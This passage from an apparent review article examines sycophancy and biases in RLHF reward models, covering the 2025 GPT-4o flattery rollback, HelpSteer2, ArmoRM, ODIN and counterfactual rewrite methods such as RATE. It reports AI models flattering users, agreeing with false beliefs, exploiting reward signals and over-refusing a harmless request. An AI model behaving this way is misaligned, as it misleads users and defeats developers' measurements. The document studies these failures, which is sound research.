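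Crowdworkers usually preferred the detailed corrections to the same sycophantic responses, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up and hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes probably came from being persuaded rather than from enjoying agreement. A rater can reward sycophancy for either reason, but the remedies differ. Fact-checking tools might help a rater who is persuaded by a false claim, but not a user who likes hearing that a plan is brilliant.

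### Why a small preference can grow

Using the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning against the same preference model, however, repeating users' mistakes and giving biased feedback both became more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases sycophancy. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$ before training. Under an idealized form of reinforcement learning, the change in that probability is

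$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over responses that agree, $m_0$ is the same average over responses that correct the user, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization. $Z$ is the average over all responses. Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. With weak optimization, this just means that agreeing responses have the higher average reward. With strong optimization, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses.

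An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30% of a model's responses agree with the false belief. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% get 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, get 3, so agreeing responses average only 0.3. At $\beta = 0.5$, training reduces agreement from 30% to 26%. At $\beta = 2$, it raises agreement to 71%, because the model has learned to produce the charming responses. A developer who compared only the average rewards would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases.

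In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps in favor of agreement were common and changed the models' behavior in every configuration they considered. But human preferences may not be the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from different stages of training. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning on example responses, so this result alone doesn't show that the preference stage is responsible. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning.

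### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that the updated model flattered them. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably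 amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates each change's effect.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Evidence | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Fixed test sets | Generally good |
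| A/B tests: thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users | Favorable |
| Hands-on testing | Internal experts | Some felt the model was "slightly" off |
| Deployment evaluation of sycophancy | None | Missing |

OpenAI released the update because user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It said its expert testers had worried about tone and style but hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In the employees' version, OpenAI had a more specific warning and put more trust in its metrics than its own account suggests.

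### Ratings that share a source

OpenAI's explanation concerns how it weighted its reward signals. The episode can also be read as a failure of discriminant validity, though OpenAI does not describe it that way. Several indicators of user approval were consistent with one another, but no test checked whether approval was distinct from a liking for agreement.

Because the A/B tests gave different versions to different users, they could show that the new model caused people to give better ratings and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, to return more often. But the tests couldn't establish whether people did so because the answers were more useful or because the chatbot was more flattering, since the ratings would look the same either way.

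The agreement among these indicators adds little evidence that they measure helpfulness, because they came from the same kind of user reacting to the same conversations. Suppose 20% of the variance in each of two ratings comes from helpfulness, 60% from a liking for agreeable responses and 20% from independent random error. If helpfulness and agreeableness are unrelated, the ratings will correlate .80 with each other but only $\sqrt{.20} \approx .45$ with helpfulness. Their agreement would mostly reflect the shared liking for agreeable responses. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, such agreement is closer to reliability than to convergent validity, because the methods are too similar.

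OpenAI also used thumbs ratings in both training and evaluation: it trained the model partly to earn them, then included them in its A/B metrics. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on such a test.

The offline evaluations fit this reading less well, because a math score doesn't depend on whether anyone feels flattered. But a model can become more flattering without getting worse at math, so good results there were no evidence against sycophancy. The expert testers were OpenAI's most independent source on the model's manner, and they were the ones who disagreed. A sycophancy evaluation would have given OpenAI a number to weigh against the favorable user metrics, though the company could still have released the model.

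Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version was also one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, so it wasn't a neutral baseline. An A/B test against such a model can only show whether the new one is better or worse than it. Several small increases in flattery could therefore each look acceptable.

### Measuring sycophancy before release

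After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch. Three months later, it published its first results for a new model in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, the sycophancy score was .145 for GPT-4o, .052 for GPT-5's fast model and .040 for its reasoning model (lower is better). In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paid users than with the latest GPT-4o.

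This closes the most obvious gap in the April tests, since good ratings can no longer mask a model's flattery. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and it doesn't specify whether the same grader produced the training and evaluation scores. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader penalizes, much as GPT-4o may have learned what users like. OpenAI reports 75% agreement between its factuality grader and people, but gives no such figure for sycophancy.

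The score also doesn't show which facet of sycophancy improved or whether the model lost warmth in the process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that GPT-5 was colder.

Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in its Petri evaluation. It also measured sycophancy after release, in a 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison). An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier considered whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly. Because the rate varies by topic, a test set with few conversations about spirituality could make a model look less sycophantic than its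 users would find it.

More recent tests also cover longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with simulated users who adapted their messages to the model's replies, in conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Any reply in a conversation could count as a failure, so these tests can catch problems that a single fixed message would miss. But they measure compliance with safety policies, and a model could comply with those policies and still flatter users, for example by telling the owner of a failing café that the business plan is brilliant.

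## Reward models with a separate score for each attribute

When a rater picks the better of two responses, the choice doesn't show whether the rater preferred it for its advice or its flattery. One remedy is to have raters score several attributes separately and train the reward model to predict each score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of a score that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who could see both parts could remove the part from length. But this works only if the separate scores measure different things.

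### The HelpSteer2 ratings

HelpSteer2 is a public Nvidia dataset with 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HelpSteer2*, 2024) had about 1,000 US-based annotators rate the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three annotators rated each response, each scoring all five attributes. The researchers kept the three annotations per response that agreed best, and they discarded about half of all annotations during the process.

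The table gives the agreement between annotators (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | Meaning of a high score | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Does what the user wanted; overall quality | .79 | 1 |
| Correctness | Accurate and complete | .79 | .94 |
| Coherence | Clear and self-consistent | .43 | .50 |
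| Complexity | Language that requires expertise | .43 | .18 |
| Verbosity | Long for what the prompt asked | .55 | .06 |

Helpfulness and correctness share 89% of their variance, so the two labels carry nearly the same information. Coherence shares 25% with helpfulness, complexity 3% and verbosity less than 1%. The paper gives only correlations with helpfulness, so complexity and verbosity could still be near-duplicates of each other.

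Coherence may look more distinct than it is because its high average rating, 3.64 out of 4, left little variation and annotators agreed on it only weakly. In the original *HelpSteer* (2023) data, where the average was 3.30, coherence correlated .63 with helpfulness.

The low figure for verbosity shows that annotators didn't give every attribute the same score. But verbosity is a neutral attribute, so a good general impression of a response is less likely to affect its verbosity score than its correctness score.

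The agreement figures also suggest that the helpfulness and correctness ratings share errors. If single annotators agree at .79, the average of three has a reliability of about

$$\frac{3 \times .79}{1 + 2 \times .79} \approx .92.$$

If annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness were independent, two averages with this reliability could correlate at most .92, even if the two attributes were the same thing. The published correlation is .943. The excess is small, and kappa is only roughly comparable to a correlation. However, the researchers had selected annotations for agreement, which raises the .79 and therefore the limit. Agreement before the last filtering step was .71, which would put the limit at .88. Annotators who overrated a response's helpfulness therefore probably tended to overrate its correctness too.

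Later versions of the data rely more on overall judgments. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same annotators rated both responses to a prompt on the five attributes and then chose between them. Their preferences correlated .90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. A model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4, so the other four labels did not improve accuracy on that benchmark.

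In *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators wrote feedback on the helpfulness of responses, and other annotators used it to edit them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected one overall preference and a short written reason for each of 40,476 pairs. HelpSteer2 remains more useful for studying how attributes correlate, because neither approach replaces its five numerical ratings.

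### How ArmoRM combines 19 outputs

A multi-attribute reward model has one output for each attribute. In the HelpSteer2 models, the final linear layer produces five numbers instead of one, and training minimizes the squared difference between these numbers and the human ratings.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model with a separate output for each of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They started with an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained to predict overall preferences, froze its network, and fitted only a new linear layer to labels from eight datasets.

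Most of the outputs correlated highly with the verbosity output. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of verbosity from each output $r_i$:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the rank correlation between $r_i'$ and verbosity zero on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. The calculation is simplest with an ordinary correlation, where $\lambda_i$ is the correlation times the ratio of the output's standard deviation to verbosity's. If those standard deviations are .8 and .5 and the correlation is .6, then $\lambda_i = .6 \times .8/.5 = .96$, so the adjustment subtracts .96 points from the output for each point of verbosity.

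A small network called a gate reads the prompt and assigns each output a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the final score is

$$R = \sum_i g_i(\text{prompt})\, r_i'.$$

ArmoRM's gate can give safety more weight for a dangerous request and less for a math problem. The researchers trained the gate on pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model that supplied its network.

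The verbosity adjustment removes the average relationship between verbosity and the score on one set of responses. Verbosity could still affect the score on other responses, and the adjustment may penalize detail that a user needs. If the model's verbosity output partly reflects overall quality, subtracting it also removes some information about quality from the score. This is plausible because most of ArmoRM's outputs correlated highly with its verbosity output, even though human ratings of verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 were almost unrelated. The responses and labels from the other datasets could also explain this difference.

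### Separate outputs are not separate constructs

An output named "honesty" may not measure honesty, though it is easy to assume that it does. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), for example, trained language models on pairs of ArmoRM's outputs and tested them on five outputs, three of which weren't used in training. The paper treats these three as new preferences, but if one of them nearly duplicates an output used in training, improvement on it isn't evidence that the model can handle a new preference. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used ArmoRM's helpfulness output alone as a helpfulness score.

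The scores for different attributes can share errors. In HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated the same responses on all five attributes, so a model trained on those ratings also learns to predict any halo effect in them. Each model also computes all its scores from the same internal representation, so an error in that representation can make all the scores wrong together. ArmoRM took its representation from a model trained to produce one overall score.

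Training can make outputs correlate more strongly than their labels do. If two labels correlate at .94, and the network can predict what they have in common but not how they differ, the two outputs will correlate at 1. This is likely to happen to some extent whenever the difference between two ratings is mostly noise.

A low correlation between two outputs doesn't show that they measure different constructs either. The outputs may differ because their labels came from different annotators or different kinds of prompts. Convergent and discriminant evidence has to come from measures outside the model and its training labels.

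Combining the outputs can hide their overlap. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained language models using the sum .65 × helpfulness + .8 × correctness + .45 × coherence. In the human ratings, the first two terms together correlate about .98 with helpfulness alone, so the choice between .65 and .8 hardly matters, even though the formula appears to balance three considerations.

### ODIN: separating length from quality

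Another approach is to make separation part of the training objective. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with a quality output $r^Q$ and a length output $r^L$. In simplified form, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r^Q + r^L) + |\rho(r^Q,\ell)| - \rho(r^L,\ell) + |w_Q \cdot w_L|,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\rho$ is a correlation within a training batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two outputs. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which makes the sum of the outputs predict people's choices. The correlation terms push the quality output toward zero correlation with length and the length output toward a perfect one. The researchers then discard the length output and train language models with $r^Q$ alone.

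The last term makes the two sets of weights perpendicular, but the outputs can still be correlated. For example, if one output depends only on feature A and the other only on feature B, their weights are perpendicular, but the outputs will correlate .8 if the features do.

The quality output's correlation with length was −.03, and it was nearly as accurate on held-out choices as an ordinary reward model (69.2% compared with 70.1%). But its accuracy still differed greatly depending on whether people had chosen the longer or shorter response. ODIN matched their choice 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer response, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%.

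People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN therefore gave the longer response the higher score more often than people chose it, despite a near-zero correlation with length.

One possible reason is that the correlation mixes responses to different prompts. A model could score all responses lower on prompts that call for long answers, which would reduce the overall correlation, and still prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that such shifts don't affect comparisons within a prompt. The longer answers may also have been better more often than people's noisy choices suggest.

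Length can be checked by counting tokens, but there is no independent measure for the quality output. Training teaches this output to predict preferences and discourages a correlation with length, so it could still reflect formatting, confidence or flattery. Chen and colleagues also had eight college students compare responses from language models trained with different rewards, matched for average length. The students preferred the models trained with ODIN. This suggests that ODIN is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the quality output measures only quality.

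### Sparse factors without attribute labels

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, let the model find its own attributes. Their reward is a sum over 1,024 hidden factors,

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0,$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ is active for a response and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight for all responses. Training maximizes

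$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\text{choices} \mid \theta, \Phi)] - \eta\,\text{KL}(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)) - \eta\,\text{KL}(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of people's choices. The model estimates a probability distribution $q$ for the factors and their weights. The other two terms penalize the distance between $q$ and prior distributions $p$ that favor sparsity, meaning that most values are close to zero. The researchers hoped that a model with few active factors would rely less on accidental patterns such as length.

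Duan and colleagues tested this on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length fell from .488 for an ordinary model to .123, but accuracy improved much less. The ordinary model scored the better response higher in only 33.6% of pairs, and they report gains of 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points for two versions of their method, so both versions still scored the worse response higher in most pairs.

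To interpret the factors, the researchers gave GPT-5 responses that strongly activated them. GPT-5 described factor 491 as step-by-step instructional writing and noted that it captured style more than correctness. It described factor 343 as mishandled safety and low-quality replies. The strongest example for factor 343 was a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon, with an activation of .97. The factor's weight is .030, so it added about .029 to that response's reward. Because no factor can subtract from the reward, either GPT-5's description is wrong or the reward model adds to the reward for bad refusals.

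Duan and colleagues also looked for the same kinds of factors in two repeat runs, with a different base model, and with a different dataset. They conclude that seven "semantic families" recur in every setting, but their table has no matching factor in 4 of the 28 comparisons. Some factors also belong to more than one family. In one repeat run, factor 823 appears under both safety refusals and compliance with unsafe requests, which are nearly opposite behaviors.

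The researchers' other checks concern the total reward or the language models trained with it, and none compares a factor with an independent measure. In one check, two experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the new model's response in 51% of comparisons and the original model's in 31%. To test the factors, people could rate a new set of responses for refusal, brevity and instructional style without seeing the activations. A valid refusal factor should correlate more with their refusal ratings than with their brevity or style ratings.

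### Is correctness part of helpfulness?

The definitions in HelpSteer2's annotation guidelines offer a good defense of its .94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating, and correctness covers completeness as well as accuracy. On these definitions, correctness is a major component of helpfulness, so a low correlation would be more worrying than a high one.

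The guidelines do separate helpfulness from correctness in some cases. In one example, the question is whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for both attributes, while a full sentence with the same content gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues also treat the correlation as an advantage, because a model trained to prefer helpful responses learns to prefer accurate ones too.

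An annotator who misses a factual mistake will overrate the response's correctness and then, reasonably, its helpfulness. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, so the shared errors alone don't establish that there is one.

Campbell and Fiske's comparison within and across methods, with each annotator treated as a method, would narrow down the explanations. If helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate much more strongly within the same annotator than between different annotators, much of the correlation comes from the individual annotator. HelpSteer2's individual ratings would allow this comparison because each response has several annotators.

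A high correlation between annotators could still reflect a halo they share, for example if fluent writing impresses all of them. A stronger test would use fact-checkers who verify each claim against sources and never rate helpfulness. If the helpfulness ratings also track these verified scores closely, correctness is a large part of helpfulness. The researcher could then give the verified facts to a new group of annotators before they rate both attributes. This should prevent most rating errors caused by missed mistakes, so if the errors in an annotator's two ratings are still correlated, halo becomes the more likely explanation.

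The two accounts also differ on which changes to a response should affect both ratings. If correctness is an ingredient of helpfulness, a factual error should lower both, but a friendlier tone should raise only helpfulness. If a friendlier tone also raises the correctness rating, the annotators' general impression of the response is affecting their judgment of the facts.

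## Changing one attribute of a response and watching the score

A researcher can also test a reward model by making a response friendlier, keeping its facts the same and checking whether the score changes. This is difficult because rewriting a text to change one attribute usually changes others as well.

### Why comparing averages isn't enough

The simplest way to measure an attribute's effect on reward is to compare existing responses without rewriting them. A researcher labels each response in a dataset as having the attribute ($W=1$) or lacking it ($W=0$), then subtracts the second group's average reward from the first's.

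Suppose a reward model ignores flattery but gives 2 extra points to any response that solves the user's problem. If 80% of the flattering responses and 50% of the others solve it, the flattering ones will score $2 \times (.80 - .50) = 0.6$ points higher on average. Comparing the two averages mixes any effect of flattery with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it, and a larger dataset won't fix this.

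Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, therefore define the quantity of interest as a causal effect. They imagine two versions of every response, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it, identical in all other respects. The average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right],$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $R$ is the reward. In the flattery example it is zero.

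The effect can differ between responses that already have the attribute and responses that lack it, so the researchers also estimate the effect separately for each group. If people mostly use lists to answer questions that suit a list, removing those lists could lower the reward by more than adding lists to other responses would raise it.

### Rewriting a response twice

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so someone has to write the other. Reber and colleagues give this job to GPT-4o, in four steps:

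1. Label each response as having or lacking the attribute.
2. Tell GPT-4o to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Tell it to reverse the attribute again in the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites, subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, and average the differences.

The estimate leaves out the original response's score because GPT-4o tends to tidy up whatever it rewrites, for example by correcting typos. Comparing an original's score with its rewrite's would include the effect of this tidying.

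Suppose a reward model gives a plain, clean response 2 points, adds 0.5 for flattery and subtracts 1 for typos. A flattering response with typos then goes through both rewrites:

| Version | Flattery | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| First rewrite | No | No | 2.0 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | 2.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives $1.5 - 2.0 = -0.5$, which wrongly suggests that flattery lowered the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value, $2.5 - 2.0 = 0.5$.

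For a response that starts with typos and no flattery, the error goes the other way. The original scores 1.0 and the flattering rewrite 2.5, so one rewrite suggests an effect of 1.5. In general, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATE is off by

$$p_0 g_0 - p_1 g_1,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of responses with and without the attribute, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the average gains from tidying them. The errors cancel if both groups are equally large and equally untidy, but a researcher can't count on that. With a second rewrite, both texts in each comparison are tidy.

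### When the side effects don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two main assumptions. They present these assumptions as sufficient, so the method may also work without them.

The first assumption is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when adding flattery as when removing it. This assumption can fail, as one published example of a sentiment rewrite shows. The original response called potatoes, tomatoes and several other vegetables popular choices. GPT-4o made it negative by calling them unpopular, then made it positive again by calling them unique and exciting options. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 separate outputs, scored the three versions .109, .090 and .107. The negative version's drop of about .02 combines the effect of its tone with the effect of its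 different factual claim.

The researchers' check for unwanted changes would probably miss this. They compare the rewards of the original responses with those of the second rewrites, which should match if GPT-4o changed only the attribute. The check catches corrected typos because the second rewrite doesn't put them back. But the vegetables scored almost the same in the original and the second rewrite, because the second rewrite undid the unwanted change.

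The second assumption is additivity, which means that the rewriter's accidental changes must shift the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Suppose that flattery adds 0.5 points to clean text but nothing to text full of typos. Both rewrites are clean, so the method estimates an effect of 0.5 even for originals full of typos, where the true effect is zero. In practice, the method measures an attribute's effect in prose like GPT-4o's. This matters little to a developer training a language model that also writes clean prose, but matters more when a reward model scores text written by people.

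The attribute also has to make sense for the response. When Reber and colleagues applied the sentiment instructions to a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o returned a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size."

### Tests with known answers

To test the method, the researchers needed attributes whose true effect they knew. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model's score should depend on the typos but not on the first letter. One such review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after each rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2 points for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across the dataset, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates as the researchers added more typos, while the double rewrite stayed close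 to zero.

In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be negligible. They resampled about 9,000 reviews to make long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. As they did, the simple comparison's estimate of length's effect grew because it included the effect of sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate was much more accurate but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

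They then tested three real reward models: ArmoRM, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM and OffsetBias, which its developers had trained to reduce several biases of FsfairX. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The published scores of eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions illustrate the pattern for length. ArmoRM's scores for the originals ran from about .08 to .14, and the three methods give these average advantages for longer answers:

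| Comparison | Advantage of longer answers |
|---|---|
| Long originals and short originals | .014 |
| Each original and its first rewrite | .019 |
| First rewrite and second rewrite | .002 |

Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show where the difference comes from. One short answer scored .134, rose to .174 when GPT-4o lengthened it, and fell only to .163 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain came from GPT-4o's rewriting rather than the added length.

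Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from the simple comparison. They also found that OffsetBias reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and that it may have started to penalize complexity.

Longer answers may still score higher in ordinary use despite this result. GPT-4o was told to lengthen the text and change nothing else, so the added words probably carried little new information. People who write longer answers often include more content, and the simple comparison counts the value of that content as an effect of length. RATE's estimate is useful to a developer worried about padding, but predicting whether a model trained on these scores will write longer answers also requires knowing the value of the extra content.

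### Five features in reward models and judges

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to compare models with people. It studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. For every question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites using four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people also chose between the two rewrites of each answer.

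The study uses two measures. Skew is how often a model scores the exaggerated version higher:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\Delta_i > 0),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the exaggerated version's score minus the other version's, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the majority of the three people:

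$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\mathbb{I}(\Delta_i > 0) - H_i\right|,$$

where $H_i$ is 1 if the majority chose the exaggerated version. A high skew isn't necessarily a fault, because people may prefer that version too. Skew also ignores the size of the difference. A reward model that added 0.01 points for every list could have a skew of 100%, though its ATE would be tiny.

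The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. They matched people most closely on structure, scoring the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people.

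For jargon, miscalibration was above 50%. If the models had chosen jargon at their usual rate without regard to which answers people preferred, they would have disagreed with people in

$$.475 \times .791 + .525 \times .209 \approx .49$$

of cases. Their choices were therefore about as far from people's choices as unrelated ones would be.

Reward models and judges differed most clearly on sycophancy. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of cases.

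This contrast may come more from training data than from the difference between reward models and judges. All four reward models learned from the same Skywork preference collection, while the judges came from three different companies. The result also covers only one aspect of sycophancy. GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, which is closer to emotional validation than to accepting a false claim.

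### How reliable were the human majorities?

Each comparison with people depends on about 100 examples and three votes per example. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by giving a unanimous vote a score of 1 and a two-to-one vote a score of 2/3, after removing ties and three-way splits. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so they would score

$$.25 \times 1 + .75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = .75.$$

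Actual agreement was 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. Raters could also call a tie, which lowers the chance level slightly, but the votes were still hardly more consistent than coin flips. Even a perfect model would often disagree with a majority of such votes, so the 40.6% is weak evidence about individual sycophantic answers.

The difference in overall rates is better supported. With the 85 sycophancy examples that remained, the margin of error around a human rate of 50% is about 11 percentage points, and the judges' rates fall well outside it. Unlike people as a group, the judges consistently favored validation. But these people were reading validation of someone else's opinion, and might have chosen differently if the opinion had been their own.

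Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%. However, the questions required technical knowledge, so three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about, rated these answers themselves. The vague and specific versions also differed in breadth as well as depth. GPT-4o wrote vague answers that covered many aspects briefly and specific answers that explained the most relevant aspect in depth, so someone who wanted an overview could reasonably prefer the "vague" version.

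The published instruction to GPT-4o for removing structure is to remove agreeable language, exactly like the instruction for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error in the appendix. If the researchers used this instruction, their structure results don't isolate the effect of structure.

### Traces in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. People had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one in the pair was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +.36 with the reward models' choices and −.12 with people's.

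The imbalance for structure is large enough for a reward model to learn from. The imbalance for jargon is small, and the data don't show whether people liked the jargon or something that came with it, such as expertise. A reward model trained on this data can't separate the two either, as in the example of flattery that always accompanies help. To show that the imbalance causes a reward model's preference, the researchers would have to train reward models on datasets that differ only in the size of the imbalance.

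### Adding pairs to the training data

They tested a remedy called counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the response people had rejected. The response people had chosen still counted as better, so the new pairs trained the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it contained jargon, for example. They used between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs for each feature.

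Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. The average hides large differences among the features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

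Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't originally chosen these features more often than people did.

The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. The added feature always appears in the rejected response, so a model can reduce its training loss by treating the feature as a sign of a bad answer, and nothing in the new pairs trains it to ignore the feature rather than penalize it.

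A similar remedy has had modest results on other reward models. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on edited pairs and measured their accuracy on three benchmarks where style can mislead. The average gains were 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 percentage points, but one model got worse on two of the benchmarks. The fine-tuning was a baseline for their own method, so these results may understate how well it can work.

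Their method leaves the network alone and changes only the weights $w$ of the final layer, which turn the internal representation into a score. For each attribute they estimate a direction $C$ along which the representation changes with that attribute, then remove part of the weights' dependence on it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new weights are perpendicular to $C$. Combining several such edits raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Even after the 18-point gain, average accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as guessing, on pairs where people's choices conflict with style.

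### Crome: training on qualities that should matter

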